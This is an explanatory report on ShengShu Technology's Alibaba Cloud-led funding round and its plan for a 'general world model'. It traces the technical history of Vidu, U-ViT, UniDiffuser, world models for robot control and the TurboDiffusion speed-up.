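# Alibaba Cloud's 2 billion yuan investment round in ShengShu and the plan for a "general world model"

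## The deal in brief and the ideas needed to follow it

On 10 April 2026 ShengShu Technology, a Beijing start-up that makes the AI video generator Vidu, announced a Series B funding round of about 2 billion yuan ($293 million). Alibaba Cloud led the round, joined by a state investment fund, an education company and several venture capital firms. The money is for what ShengShu calls a "general world model", a single system that can both generate video and control a robot. According to Mo and Kim of Reuters, the company describes such a model as a step toward artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the range of human abilities) in the physical world. ShengShu did not say when the system would go on sale.

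A group from Tsinghua University founded ShengShu in March 2023. Its founder and chief scientist, Zhu Jun, is also deputy dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The chief executive, Luo Yihang, joined in March 2025 from the cloud business of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, according to *34亿元！生数科技B+轮融资创纪录* (刘, 2026).

Vidu, which ShengShu launched in April 2024, turns a written prompt or a picture into a short video. Vidu Q3, the version on sale at the time of the round, makes clips of up to 16 seconds with matching sound. It also offers reference-to-video, in which the customer supplies pictures of people, objects or scenes and the model has to keep their appearance the same throughout the clip.

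Alibaba Cloud, the cloud computing arm of the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba, rents out servers and access to AI models. It was already a sales channel for ShengShu. Customers can use Vidu through Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio, according to MarTech Series' *ShengShu Launches Vidu Q3 Reference-to-Video with Expanded Visual and Audio Capabilities*, a reprint of ShengShu's press release. Alibaba also competes with ShengShu through its own video generator, HappyHorse, which appears in Alibaba Cloud's *Model, AI infrastructure updates, AI-native platform and agent products released*.

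### Shares, lead investors and valuations

In a venture round, a start-up sells new shares to investors. The cash goes into the company, and existing shareholders end up with a smaller percentage of it. Rounds are named by letter, and by Series B a start-up has usually found paying customers. The lead investor negotiates the price and terms and usually puts in the most money. The other investors mostly accept what the lead has agreed.

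The pre-money valuation is what a company and its new investors agree the company is worth just before the new money arrives. The post-money valuation is that figure plus the new money. Suppose a company has 8 million shares and a pre-money valuation of 80 million yuan, or 10 yuan a share. It raises 20 million yuan by issuing 2 million new shares. The post-money valuation is then 100 million yuan, and the new investors hold 20 per cent. A lead investor that supplied 12 million of the 20 million yuan holds 12 per cent. The stake of a founder who owned half the old shares falls from 50 per cent to 40 per cent, but at the new price it is still worth 40 million yuan.

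*生数科技拟赴港IPO募资或超5亿美元* (钟, 2026) puts ShengShu's post-money valuation in the April round at more than $2 billion. At that valuation, the round's investors together bought less than 15 per cent of the company.

### How a diffusion model makes a video

Vidu is a diffusion model: a generative model that learns to remove noise from data, and then creates new data by starting from noise alone. Training begins with a real clip, which for a computer is a long list of numbers, x, recording the colour and brightness of every point in every frame (in practice the list is usually a compressed version). The training program draws a second list of the same length, ε, at random from a bell curve, and mixes the two:

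xₜ = √kₜ · x + √(1 − kₜ) · ε

Here t is the step number, and kₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. At low steps the mixture looks like a slightly grainy copy of the clip, and at the highest it looks like television static. A neural network receives the mixture, the step number and a caption c, and outputs an estimate of the noise, f(xₜ, t, c). Training adjusts the network to make the squared error of that estimate as small as possible:

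L = E ‖ε − f(xₜ, t, c)‖²

E is the average over many clips, many random draws of noise and all the steps. L is the training loss, the number that training reduces.

For example, if a point's true brightness is 0.8, kₜ is 0.64 and the random draw is −0.5, the mixture is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.34. If the network outputs −0.5, algebra turns 0.34 back into 0.8, and if it outputs −0.4, the squared error is 0.01. The network can't predict the noise well from 0.34 alone. It has to use the rest of the clip and the caption, so training pushes it to learn what things look like and how they usually move. Much of the case for building robots on top of a video generator depends on this side effect.

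To make a new clip, the program starts from pure static. The network estimates the noise, the program removes part of it and feeds the slightly cleaner result back in, and the cycle repeats, often dozens of times. Removing all the noise in one step would produce a blur, because pure static is compatible with a vast number of clips and the guess with the smallest squared error is roughly their average. With small steps, the process can settle on one clip, forming the broad layout early and the fine detail late.

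ShengShu's first robot model, Motus, uses a closely related method. In *Motus*, Bi, Tan and colleagues (2025) train their network to predict the difference ε − x instead of ε. They call this difference a velocity because it gives the direction and speed at which a clip turns into noise as the two are blended along a straight line. Generation follows the line backwards. They also apply the method to a robot's movements, which are lists of numbers just as pictures are, so a network can learn to clean up a noisy movement in the same way as a noisy frame.

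### Tokens and transformers

In 2022 ShengShu's founders designed U-ViT, which uses a transformer as the network that estimates the noise. A transformer treats its input as a sequence of pieces, or tokens. In text a token is a word or part of one; in video it is typically a small patch of the picture, sometimes spanning a few frames. For each token, the network scores how relevant every other token is and blends in information from them according to the scores. This operation is called attention. When the network processes a patch showing a face in the last second of a clip, it can directly use information from the patches that showed the face in the first second, which helps keep the face the same. With full attention, a clip with twice as many tokens needs four times as many comparisons, which adds computing time. Attention can also combine different kinds of tokens, such as words, video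 patches and robot movements, provided each is represented as a list of numbers of suitable length.

### The robot and the cup

The idea of a world model is much older than video generators. *世界模型* (2026), an overview in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), traces it to the British psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the brain carries a small-scale model of reality and uses it to try things out in advance. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the idea into modern deep learning in 2018 with a game-playing agent that could practise inside a simulation it had learned, which they called a dream.

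In the strict sense a world model predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and an action:

p(s′ ∣ s, a)

This is the probability of the next state s′, given the present state s and the action a. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) places the formula in a loop. The agent acts, the environment changes by its own rules, and the agent receives a partial observation from which it has to work out the new state. The world model is the agent's learned approximation of those rules. The observation is partial because a camera, for example, does not show how heavy a cup is or how slippery the table is. Many systems therefore predict what the camera will show next and leave the full state implicit.

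Getting a robot arm to follow an instruction to push a cup of water onto a coaster is a problem in embodied AI, the branch of AI that controls physical bodies. Four kinds of model could be used for this task, and Bi and colleagues write each as a probability. In the table, which shortens their notation, o is the present camera frame, o′ the frames that follow, a the robot's next movements and ℓ the written instruction.

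| Model | Formula | With the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Video generator | p(o′ ∣ o, ℓ) | A believable clip of a robot pushing a cup |
| World model | p(o′ ∣ o, a) | What the camera will show after this particular push |
| Policy | p(a ∣ o, ℓ) | Which push to make |
| Joint video-action model | p(o′, a ∣ o, ℓ) | A push, together with the frames that should follow it |

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The common kind in robotics today is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps camera images and an instruction directly to movements without predicting future frames.

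A video generator and a world model both output frames, and their clips may look identical. They differ in what happens to the action. Suppose that in the training videos people push cups near the base nine times out of ten, and the cup slides; the tenth push lands on the rim, and the cup tips over. A generator that has learned those videos perfectly, and gets the caption "a robot pushes a cup", will show a sliding cup in 90 per cent of its clips. That is correct as a summary of the videos. It is no help to a robot about to push the rim, for which a world model should predict a spill nearly every time. In effect the generator averages over all the pushes people tend to make:

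p(o′ ∣ o) = Σₐ p(o′ ∣ o, a) · p(a ∣ o)

A more exact caption ("the gripper hits the rim") closes some of the gap. But words describe a push only roughly, and a robot needs numbers for its direction, speed and height. *世界模型到底是什么？* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news site 机器之心, points out that video seldom comes with a record of the actions and forces behind the changes it shows. A generator trained on such video has to infer the push from its effects, if it represents the push at all.

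A world model predicts the result of an action but does not select the action. To choose one, a robot can propose several pushes, run each through the model, score the predicted results against the instruction and carry out the best push. Or it can use a joint model, which generates a push and its expected result together.

### What ShengShu means by a general world model

ShengShu uses the term more broadly. Dou (2026), in *Chinese AI Startup ShengShu Bags USD293 Million in Alibaba Cloud-Led Fundraiser*, describes the company's aim as a universal system that can model, reason, predict and act in both the digital and the physical world. A later paper by Zhu's group, summarised by 机器之心, lists three abilities: understanding the present situation, imagining what different choices would lead to, and acting. Each new observation corrects the model. In terms of the cup example, such a system combines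 a world model and a policy with the estimate of the present state that both depend on.

The same paper sets out five levels, which 机器之心 explains using a glass pushed to the edge of a table. At L1, a model generates a clip of the glass falling and breaking. At L2, the user can change the viewpoint or the direction of the push, and the scene responds. At L3, a robot has to predict whether its hand can reach the glass in time, and then grab it. An L4 system would notice the danger without being told and learn from a failed attempt, while an L5 system would organise several agents to do the job. Zhu's group thinks existing systems have begun to reach the first three levels, while the upper two remain open problems.

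So plain video generation counts as the lowest level of a general world model, even though it need not take any action as input. The Physical Intelligence Team uses a stricter definition, writing that large video generators such as OpenAI's Sora are "not all world models in the strict decision-centric sense". On ShengShu's scale, the formula p(s′ ∣ s, a) applies only from L2 upward. The company also uses the term "general world model" for individual products. In September 2026, ShengShu Technology (2026) presented Motus2, a model for fine manipulation by robots, as "a self-evolving general world model", so the phrase can mean either the distant goal of the funding or a model that already exists.

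ShengShu divides the work into two branches. The world generation model (WGM) produces video and sound, and the company sells it as Vidu. The world action model (WAM) is for robots, and its first version was Motus, which ShengShu and Tsinghua released in December 2025. Other groups also use the term "world action model" for any system that links predicting future states to generating actions. ShengShu's versions predict video and movements together. According to the press release in MarTech Series, both branches are built on a shared Foundation World Model.

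The argument for a shared base is mostly about data. Zhu told 科技日报 that internet video can teach basic physical common sense, such as that objects do not vanish and cups do not float upwards, while robot recordings are needed to learn whether a particular grip will slip or a certain force will break something. Video is abundant, but robot recordings are scarce and expensive because people have to demonstrate a task repeatedly in motion-capture gear, or robots have to practise on real production lines. If what a network learns from video carries over to robots, a fairly small amount of robot data might be enough to connect that knowledge to action.

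The published version of Motus tests that idea using a video component built from Wan 2.2, an openly available Alibaba model, rather than ShengShu's own video generator. Bi and colleagues chose Wan 2.2 for its accessibility and ease of use.

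## 2022 to 2024: from a Tsinghua laboratory to the first Vidu

The research behind Vidu is older than ShengShu. Zhu Jun spent most of 2007 to 2011 at Carnegie Mellon University and has directed the basic theory centre of Tsinghua's Institute for AI since 2019, according to The Org's *Jun Zhu*. Bao Fan, now ShengShu's chief technology officer, is his former student, according to NeuronFeed. The two first worked with colleagues on the mathematics of diffusion. One of their 2022 methods, DPM-Solver, makes a picture in about ten noise-removal steps, while older methods could need a thousand.

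In September 2022 the group turned to the network that estimates the noise. Bao, Nie and colleagues (2022) proposed U-ViT in *All are Worth Words* and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR the following year. U-ViT later became the core of Vidu.

### U-ViT: every input becomes a token

Nearly all image diffusion models at the time estimated the noise with a U-Net, a convolutional network in which each operation combines a point only with its near neighbours. To relate distant parts of a picture, a U-Net shrinks the picture in stages, processes the small version and enlarges it again. Shortcuts carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half.

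U-ViT keeps the shortcuts and drops the shrinking. It is a vision transformer (ViT), a transformer that treats a picture as a sequence of small square patches. For a photograph of 256 × 256 points, training goes as follows:

1. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress pictures and restore them, turns the photograph into a grid of 32 × 32 cells with four numbers in each. Bao and colleagues took theirs ready-made from Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator.
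2. The training program adds noise to the grid and cuts it into patches of 2 × 2 cells, which makes 256 patches. Each patch becomes a token, to which the network adds a learned marker of its position.
3. The step number becomes one more token, and so does the condition, for example the label "goldfish". A written caption supplies a whole series of tokens.
4. All the tokens pass through a stack of identical attention blocks. At the end the network converts the patch tokens into an estimate of the noise.

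The shortcuts, which Bao and colleagues call long skip connections, link early blocks to late ones. The largest U-ViT has 29 blocks and 14 such connections. The output of block 1 also goes to block 29, that of block 2 to block 28, and so on towards the middle. The last blocks need exact local detail to estimate the noise at every point, and the connections supply detail that many rounds of mixing may have blurred.

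To test each design choice, the group trained versions that differed only in that choice, mostly on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 tiny training pictures. They scored the results by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image-recognition network turns thousands of real and generated pictures into lists of features, and FID measures how far apart the two sets' averages and spreads are. A lower score is better. A good score means the generated pictures look right as a collection, but individual pictures can still be bad.

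Dropping the long skip connections made the score worse, on CIFAR10 and later on the much larger ImageNet collection as well. How the late block takes in the early detail also mattered. If h is the list of numbers arriving from the previous block and h′ the list arriving through the shortcut, simply adding them (h + h′) brought no benefit. Each transformer block already adds its input to its output, so h contains h′ in that form anyway. The best variant joined the two lists end to end and let the network learn how to mix them:

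h_new = W · [h, h′]

where W is a learned table of weights. Treating the step number as a token worked better than using it to rescale the numbers inside each block. Without position markers the model produced no meaningful pictures at all, since attention by itself has no notion of where a patch belongs.

Increasing the model from 9 to 13 blocks improved its score, but a further increase to 17 did not, at least within 50,000 training steps. The model also needed small patches, and its score improved as their side shrank from 8 to 2. Small patches mean many tokens, so the group compressed larger pictures first.

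The main scores, from the tables of Bao and colleagues, are these:

| Test | U-ViT | A diffusion model with a U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 2.29 | 3.60 (latent diffusion model) |
| ImageNet, 512 × 512 | 4.05 | 3.85 (ADM, with an enlarging stage) |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64, uncompressed | 4.26 | 2.07 (ADM, similar size) |
| Captioned photographs (MS-COCO), 256 × 256 | 5.48 | 7.32 (the group's own U-Net) |

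The 2.29 was a record among diffusion models, but it was partly due to an improved image decoder. The same trained U-ViT scored 2.65 with the original decoder. For a fairer test, the group replaced U-ViT with a U-Net that needed about the same computing per pass and had more parameters (646 million against 501 million). The U-Net scored 10.69 and U-ViT 6.58. With guidance, a standard trick in which the program runs the network with and without the condition and exaggerates the difference, the U-Net scored 2.66 and U-ViT 2.29. U-ViT was therefore better, though by much less once both models used guidance, and it was clearly behind on uncompressed pictures.

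One qualitative result is relevant to generating video from written prompts. Given the caption "a baseball player swinging a bat at a ball", the U-Net generated neither bat nor ball, a small U-ViT generated the ball, and a deeper one generated both. Bao and colleagues suspect that this is because text and image interact in every block of U-ViT but only at certain layers of the U-Net, though they did not test that explanation separately.

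### Did U-ViT come first?

In December 2022, three months after U-ViT, two researchers in the United States published a very similar design, the Diffusion Transformer (DiT), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022). Like U-ViT, DiT divides the grid produced by Stable Diffusion's autoencoder into patches and feeds them to a transformer. The best DiT model scored an FID of 2.27 on ImageNet at 256 × 256. The difference from U-ViT's 2.29 is not meaningful, because small implementation details can shift an FID by more than that.

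The two designs differ in how the network receives the step number and the condition. U-ViT takes them in as tokens, while DiT uses them to compute how much to scale and shift the numbers inside each block, a method called adaptive layer normalisation. Peebles and Xie also tried the extra tokens, and after 400,000 training steps the FID of their preferred method was nearly half that of the token version. Bao and colleagues had found that tokens worked better, but they tested a small model on CIFAR10, whereas Peebles and Xie used their largest model on ImageNet and set each block to pass its input through unchanged at the start of training. Neither group tested which of these differences explains the opposite results. There is some reason to distrust small tests here, because an extra convolution at U-ViT's output helped on CIFAR10 but worsened the score on ImageNet from 2.78 to 3.14 under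 the noise schedule of the record model.

DiT also has no long skip connections, which Bao and colleagues called crucial. They were crucial for U-ViT, but DiT, which was built and trained differently, evidently reached the same quality without them.

Peebles and Xie added a systematic study of size. They trained twelve models, in four sizes with three patch sizes each, and found that more computing per pass reliably gave a better FID, which is useful to know before spending a large budget. *Generative Models* (2026) describes DiT and its variants as a dominant family and as the basis of OpenAI's video generator Sora. Peebles co-wrote OpenAI's 2024 report on Sora.

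When Zhu presented Vidu in April 2024, he called U-ViT the world's first architecture to fuse diffusion and transformers, according to unwire.hk (2024). *China's first Sora-level text-to-video large model Vidu unveiled* (Cheng, 2024) reports a more careful claim that ShengShu made to China Daily, that its architecture dates from September 2022, before Sora adopted its own. The dates support ShengShu's claim but not Zhu's. Bao and colleagues themselves discuss VQ-Diffusion, presented at CVPR in 2022, which already used a transformer to clean up sequences of image codes, and GenViT, a small vision transformer from the same year. U-ViT beat both by a wide margin, scoring 3.11 on CIFAR10 against GenViT's 20.20 (lower is better), so it is fair to credit the Tsinghua group with an early demonstration that a transformer could match a U-Net. U-ViT is older than DiT, but that does not show that OpenAI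 took anything from it.

### A company and UniDiffuser in the same month

ShengShu was founded in March 2023, and the group posted its next paper that month. Six of the paper's ten authors, including Zhu and Bao, listed ShengShu as an affiliation. According to TMTPost, RealAI, an AI company with Tsinghua ties, incubated the start-up with Ant Group and Baidu Ventures. Ant Group also led the first funding round that June, according to Yicai Global (2023).

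Tang Jiayu, a co-founder and Tsinghua computer science graduate, was the company's chief executive for its first two years. When Luo Yihang took over, Tang became president, responsible for strategy, branding and finance (zhangxinyue, 2025, *Shengshu Technology Appoints Former ByteDance AI Executive as CEO*). Accounts of the company's origin differ slightly. *Chinese Startup Shengshu AI Launches Sora-Like Text-to-Video Tool* (Zhang, 2024) traces the founders to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Caixin Global (2024) and Dou name the Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which fits the affiliations on the group's papers.

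The March paper, *One Transformer Fits All Distributions in Multi-Modal Diffusion at Scale* (Bao, Nie and colleagues, 2023), introduced UniDiffuser, a single network that can generate a picture from a text, a caption from a picture, or a picture and caption together. An ordinary text-to-image model learns only the probability of a picture given a text, so each of the other two tasks needs its own model. To train one network for all three, the researchers added noise to both the pictures and the text and gave each its own noise level.

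Let x be a picture and y its text, both as lists of numbers, and let i and j be their noise levels. The training program mixes each with its own random noise, in the same way as before:

xᵢ = √kᵢ · x + √(1 − kᵢ) · εˣ

yⱼ = √kⱼ · y + √(1 − kⱼ) · εʸ

The network f receives both mixtures and both levels, and estimates both lists of noise at once:

L = E ‖[εˣ, εʸ] − f(xᵢ, yⱼ, i, j)‖²

The square brackets join the two lists end to end. For every training example, the program draws i and j independently, each between 1 and a maximum T, typically 1,000. Training therefore covers nearly clean pictures with very noisy texts, very noisy pictures with nearly clean texts, and everything in between.

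After training, the user chooses a task by choosing the levels:

| Task | Noise level of the picture | Noise level of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Picture from a given text | falls from T to 0 | stays at 0 |
| Text from a given picture | stays at 0 | falls from T to 0 |
| Picture and text together | falls from T to 0 | falls in step with the picture's |
| Picture alone | falls from T to 0 | stays at T |
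| Text alone | stays at T | falls from T to 0 |

Take the caption "a rabbit in a space suit". At level 0 the caption is clean, and the network can use it while it removes noise from the picture. This is conditional generation. At level T the caption is pure noise. It carries no information about the picture, so the best estimate of the picture's noise is the one the network would make with no text at all:

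E[εˣ ∣ xᵢ, y_T] ≈ E[εˣ ∣ xᵢ]

That is unconditional generation. In joint generation, both noise levels fall together, so the picture and caption form at the same time and influence each other at every step. Guidance requires no extra training, because the network already produces estimates with and without the text.

The group used U-ViT as the network and fed it the two noise levels as two of its tokens. They trained it on subsets of LAION-5B, a public collection of web images paired with text, starting with about 2 billion pairs and finishing with 193 million selected ones. Training took about 28 days on 88 Nvidia A100 processors, or about 59,000 processor-hours.

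UniDiffuser scored an FID of 9.71 (lower is better) on images generated from MS-COCO captions, compared with 10.09 for Versatile Diffusion, an earlier general-purpose model. Among specialised models, OpenAI's DALL·E 2 scored 10.39, Stable Diffusion 8.59 and Google's Parti 7.23. UniDiffuser, a single network for five tasks, was therefore roughly level with some dedicated text-to-image models of 2022 but behind the best. Its captions were weaker. Bao and colleagues acknowledged that the text did not read smoothly and attributed this to the noisy web data.

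In the formula, x and y can be any two kinds of data that can be written as suitable lists of numbers, not just pictures and text. ShengShu's robot model Motus later used the same scheme for video and robot movements.

### The Vidu paper

OpenAI announced Sora in February 2024 and showed clips of up to 60 seconds. At that point, Vidu could reportedly generate only four seconds of video. The limit was 16 seconds when ShengShu and Tsinghua unveiled Vidu at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing on 27 April, according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Startup Unveils AI Video Software to Rival OpenAI’s Sora* (2024). A technical paper, *Vidu* (2024), followed in May.

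The design extends U-ViT from images to video. A video autoencoder first compresses the clip in height, width and time. The program then cuts the compressed clip into three-dimensional patches, each covering a small area over a short stretch of time. The patches, the step number and the text all become tokens, which a U-ViT with long skip connections uses to estimate the noise. Because a transformer accepts sequences of any length, the same network handles clips of different durations and treats a still image as a one-frame video. The model can produce up to 16 seconds of 1080p video (1,920 × 1,080 pixels) in a single generation.

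Training also requires a description of every clip, and there were too many clips for people to describe. The developers therefore trained a separate captioning model, with an emphasis on describing movement, and used it to label all the training videos. A customer may type five words where the captioning model would have written fifty, so Vidu first rewrites the customer's prompt into a form that suits the video model.

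Some smaller experiments in the paper point towards the company's later work. Given one picture or a few frames, Vidu could generate the frames that follow. In terms of the cup example, this is still a video generator, because the input is a picture and text, with no action. The developers were also surprised to find that they could train Vidu on only still photographs of a particular dog and then have it generate videos of that dog. Reference-to-video later turned this ability into a product that needed no separate training for each subject.

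The paper gives no model size, amount of training data, computing power, compression ratio, frame rate or benchmark score, so an outsider has little basis for judging the model. The developers credit U-ViT with breaking the old limit of a few seconds of video, but they don't compare it with a U-Net trained on the same videos. The increase from four to 16 seconds within about two months could owe as much to data and computing power as to the architecture.

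The comparison with Sora is similarly limited. Sora was not open to the public, so the developers gave Vidu two of the prompts that OpenAI had published with its own clips, one for a stack of old televisions and one for a white off-road car on a mountain track, and set frames from both models side by side. They concluded that Vidu was comparable "to some extent", though in their abstract they called it "on par with Sora". ShengShu went further in its publicity, claiming that Vidu "fully matches" its international counterparts, according to TechNode (2024). Chen Chen, a partner at the consultancy Analysys, thought Sora was still far ahead in the length, diversity and richness of its videos, according to Sixth Tone. In *Vidu, China's new text-to-video AI, excels at generating pandas and dragons*, The Decoder also judged that Vidu fell short. Newer models have since replaced both.

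Zhu told the forum that Vidu could generate scenes consistent with the laws of physics. Near the end of the paper, however, the developers concede that interactions between different subjects sometimes deviate from those laws, and say they expect further scaling to solve the problem. The admission is still relevant because the flaw, though minor in advertising clips, is much more serious for a robot, whose pushes and grips are interactions of this kind.

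### Why 16 seconds was expensive

A rough count of tokens shows why most video generators of the time stopped at four seconds. The count assumes that the clip runs at 24 frames a second. ShengShu has not published Vidu's compression figures, so the count also assumes that the autoencoder and patches together shrink the clip by a factor of 4 in time and 16 along each side of the picture. The 16 matches the setup of Peebles and Xie, whose autoencoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8 and whose smallest patches are 2 cells wide. The 4 is only a convenient illustration.

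Sixteen seconds then make 384 frames, and the number of tokens is

(384 / 4) × (1,920 / 16) × (1,080 / 16) = 96 × 120 × 67.5 = 777,600

(The half appears because 1,080 is not a multiple of 16. A working system would pad or crop the picture.) The uncompressed clip has about 796 million points, so the assumed compression reduces the length of the sequence by a factor of 1,024. It is still very long. With full attention, the number of comparisons in each block is the square of the number of tokens:

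777,600² ≈ 605 billion pairs

A four-second clip has 194,400 tokens and about 38 billion pairs. A clip four times as long therefore requires sixteen times as many comparisons. The other operations in a transformer grow only in proportion to the number of tokens, so the total computation increases by a factor of between four and sixteen. The ImageNet pictures on which the group first tested U-ViT had 256 patches each, or about 66,000 pairs. The network repeats this work in each block and at each step of noise removal, and guidance doubles it.

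Generating a 16-second video as four separate four-second clips and joining them takes a quarter of the comparisons needed to generate it all at once. But the model then can't relate the tokens of one clip to those of another, so a face or a room may change at each join. Generating the whole video at once avoids the joins, but U-ViT doesn't reduce the number of comparisons this takes, since it needs as many tokens as any other transformer with the same patches.

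### Was Vidu China's first video model?

CogVideo, a text-to-video model with 9.4 billion parameters that took prompts in Chinese, appeared in 2022 with openly available code, before ShengShu released Vidu. It also came from Tsinghua, but from a different group. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who co-founded Zhipu AI in 2019, oversaw the CogVideo series, according to labindex's *Jie Tang (唐杰)*. The claim in a news story on the April 2026 funding round, carried by the American radio station WDEZ, that no Chinese company had released a video generator before Vidu is therefore wrong, or at best true in a very narrow sense.

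One could exclude CogVideo as university research and call Vidu the first model from a company, but only by counting a demonstration as a release. ShengShu demonstrated Vidu in April 2024, and the public could not use it until the end of July. By then, Zhipu AI and the video platform Kuaishou already offered text-to-video services, according to Jiang in *Sora finds a new rival in China*.

The claim made at the launch was narrower. Xinhua's *China-developed text-to-video large AI model unveiled in Beijing* (2024) called Vidu the country's first large video model with "extended duration, exceptional consistency and dynamic capabilities". Later retellings seem to have dropped these qualifiers. Vidu's 16-second clips were far longer than those of earlier Chinese models, so the claim is plausible on duration. Consistency and dynamism have no agreed threshold, so nobody can check which model reached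 it first.

The first clips customers could make also differed in length from those in the claim. In June 2024 ShengShu was already advertising 32-second clips with sound, according to Sun (2024). The version that opened to the public in July made clips of four or eight seconds, as Jiang reported, and took about 30 seconds to make a four-second one.

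## 2024 to April 2026: Vidu becomes a business

ShengShu opened Vidu to the public worldwide on 30 July 2024. Anyone could sign up with an email address, according to Pandaily's *Vidu Launches Globally, with Baidu's AIHC Support for Large-Scale Video Model Training*. Users could make clips from text or a starting picture. They could also use a function called Character To Video, which let them upload a picture of a person or cartoon figure and describe what it should do. A company representative told EyeShenzhen (2024) that users might later supply several characters and a scene and have the characters act in it, much as in a film. Much of ShengShu's product work over the next two years went into that idea.

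### From one character to a cast with sound

In September 2024 ShengShu Technology (2024) extended the function from people to animals, objects and visual styles. The maximum clip length doubled to 32 seconds, according to TechNode's *China's Sora competitor Vidu teases feature to maintain subject consistency* (2024). Two months later, Vidu 1.5 could combine unrelated pictures in one clip. ShengShu Technology's *Vidu 1.5 launch marks new emergence in multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example of combining a photo of a person, a picture of an outfit with roses and a shot of a moped into a clip of that person riding the moped in a rose-patterned shirt. Customers could also upload three photos of one subject to show it from more than one side.

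Vidu 2.0 competed mainly on price, and Vidu Q1 added sound and smoother transitions, according to Content Engine LLC's *Vidu Launches Q2 "Reference-to-Video"*. Q1 began accepting up to seven reference images in July 2025, according to ShengShu Technology's *Vidu Q1 Model Update Unveils Multi-Reference Feature* (2025). With Vidu Q2, ShengShu then focused on expressive acting and sought to compete with two American models, OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1, according to TMTPost's *ShengShu Launches New Generative AI Video Model*.

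ShengShu Technology's *Vidu Showcases "China Speed" in Advancing AI Video Into Production* (2026) describes two products released in January 2026. Q2 Reference-to-Video Pro accepts two videos and four pictures as references, so a customer can take a movement from one clip and a face from a photograph. It can also change one element of a finished clip without regenerating the whole sequence. Vidu Q3 generates 16 seconds of video and sound in a single pass, including speech with matching lip movements. That is half the length announced in September 2024, but the company called Q3 the first long-form model with built-in sound.

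The lead was narrow, since Alibaba's Wan 2.6 and xAI's Grok Imagine both reach 15 seconds with sound, according to *Vidu Q3 Review*, a comparison by WaveSpeedAI, which resells these models. Q3 differs more in a feature WaveSpeedAI calls Smart Cuts, which automatically determines when to change the viewpoint or location and produces a clip with several shots. Wan 2.6 customers have to request multiple shots.

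Q3 Reference-to-Video, released with the funding news in April 2026, combined the two lines. The references can include costumes, props and visual styles, and the clips come with Q3's sound. MarTech Series also lists new visual effects, such as particles and flowing liquids, and sound effects that follow the motion.

### Why a face is hard to keep

The caption "a woman in a red coat" fits millions of women, and each generation starts from fresh noise, so two clips made from the same caption will show two different people. Attention can't prevent this because it works only within a single clip.

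A photograph narrows the choice but creates other problems. It shows only one side of the person, so the model has to invent the other side and keep it consistent whenever the person turns round. The photograph also mixes the person's lasting features, such as the shape of the nose, with the light, expression and angle of that moment. The result looks like a cut-out pasted into the scene if the network copies too much, and is only a lookalike if it copies too little. With two people in the clip, the model can also mix up their traits, for example by putting one person's coat on the other. ShengShu presented Vidu 1.5 as a solution to this blending.

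ShengShu Technology's releases mostly describe what reference-to-video does for customers. The company credits Vidu 1.5 with "long-context capabilities" like those of large language models, which can draw on a long stretch of earlier text as they write, but it gives no network design or error rate. The phrase probably means that the reference pictures become extra tokens in the same sequence as the video, so every patch of the clip can attend to them at every step of noise removal. U-ViT already treated all its inputs as tokens, so this would be a small change to the design. It would also explain why the model needs no separate training for each subject.

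If so, the references add little computation. Under the compression assumed earlier for a 16-second clip, a full-size picture adds 8,100 tokens to the video's 777,600, so seven pictures lengthen the sequence by 7 per cent and raise the number of attention comparisons by about 15 per cent. Training the network to take the right things from the pictures is harder, and ShengShu had not fully solved that problem with Q3. WaveSpeedAI, which otherwise recommends the model, lists character consistency in busy scenes among its weaknesses.

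### TurboDiffusion: five seconds of video in 1.9 seconds

In December 2025 researchers from Tsinghua, ShengShu and the University of California, Berkeley published a way to make existing video generators much faster. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *TurboDiffusion*, combined four changes:

- **Fewer steps.** A copy of the model, the student, learns to reach in three or four large steps the result that the original reaches in 100 small ones. This is called step distillation.
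- **Fewer comparisons.** Attention calculates only the most relevant tenth of the comparisons between tokens in full. A cheaper approximation covers much of the rest.
- **Coarser numbers in attention.** The remaining comparisons use numbers with fewer digits, which the processor can multiply faster.
- **Coarser numbers everywhere else.** The network's weights and intermediate results become 8-bit whole numbers, which can take only 256 values. Each block of 128 × 128 weights gets its own scale. If the steps of that scale are 0.005 apart, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 25 steps, or 0.125. This roughly halves the size of the model.

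The first two changes require training. The researchers train one copy of the model to use sparse attention and another to run in fewer steps, then merge both sets of changes into a single model.

They tested the method on Alibaba's open Wan models, not on Vidu, using one RTX 5090, an Nvidia consumer graphics card. The table gives their times for a 5-second clip. FastVideo is an earlier acceleration method. The last column is calculated by assuming the card rents for 50 US cents an hour, a round figure chosen for illustration.

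| Wan model and picture size | Original | FastVideo | TurboDiffusion | Speed-up | Card rental per clip, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, 480p | 184 s | 5.3 s | 1.9 s | 97 times | 2.6 cents, 0.03 cents |
| 14 billion, 480p | 1,676 s | 26.3 s | 9.9 s | 169 times | 23 cents, 0.14 cents |
| 14 billion, 720p | 4,767 s | 72.6 s | 24 s | 199 times | 66 cents, 0.33 cents |
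| 14 billion, 720p, from a picture | 4,549 s | not available | 38 s | 120 times | 63 cents, 0.53 cents |

Most of the speedup comes from cutting the number of steps from 100 to three, which reduces the work by a factor of about 33. All the other changes together account for the remaining factor of about 3 on the smallest model and about 6 on the 14-billion-parameter model at 720p. FastVideo, which also uses three steps, is about 35 times faster than the original on the smallest model, which fits this estimate.

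The loss of quality is harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues call it negligible, but their evidence is sample frames, which can't show flicker or jerky movement. They report no scores or viewer tests. They also recommend four steps for the best quality, while the times above are for three. A fourth step would raise the 1.9 seconds to about 2.5. The times also exclude processing the prompt and converting the compressed clip into viewable frames, which make up a larger share of the total once the rest takes only two seconds.

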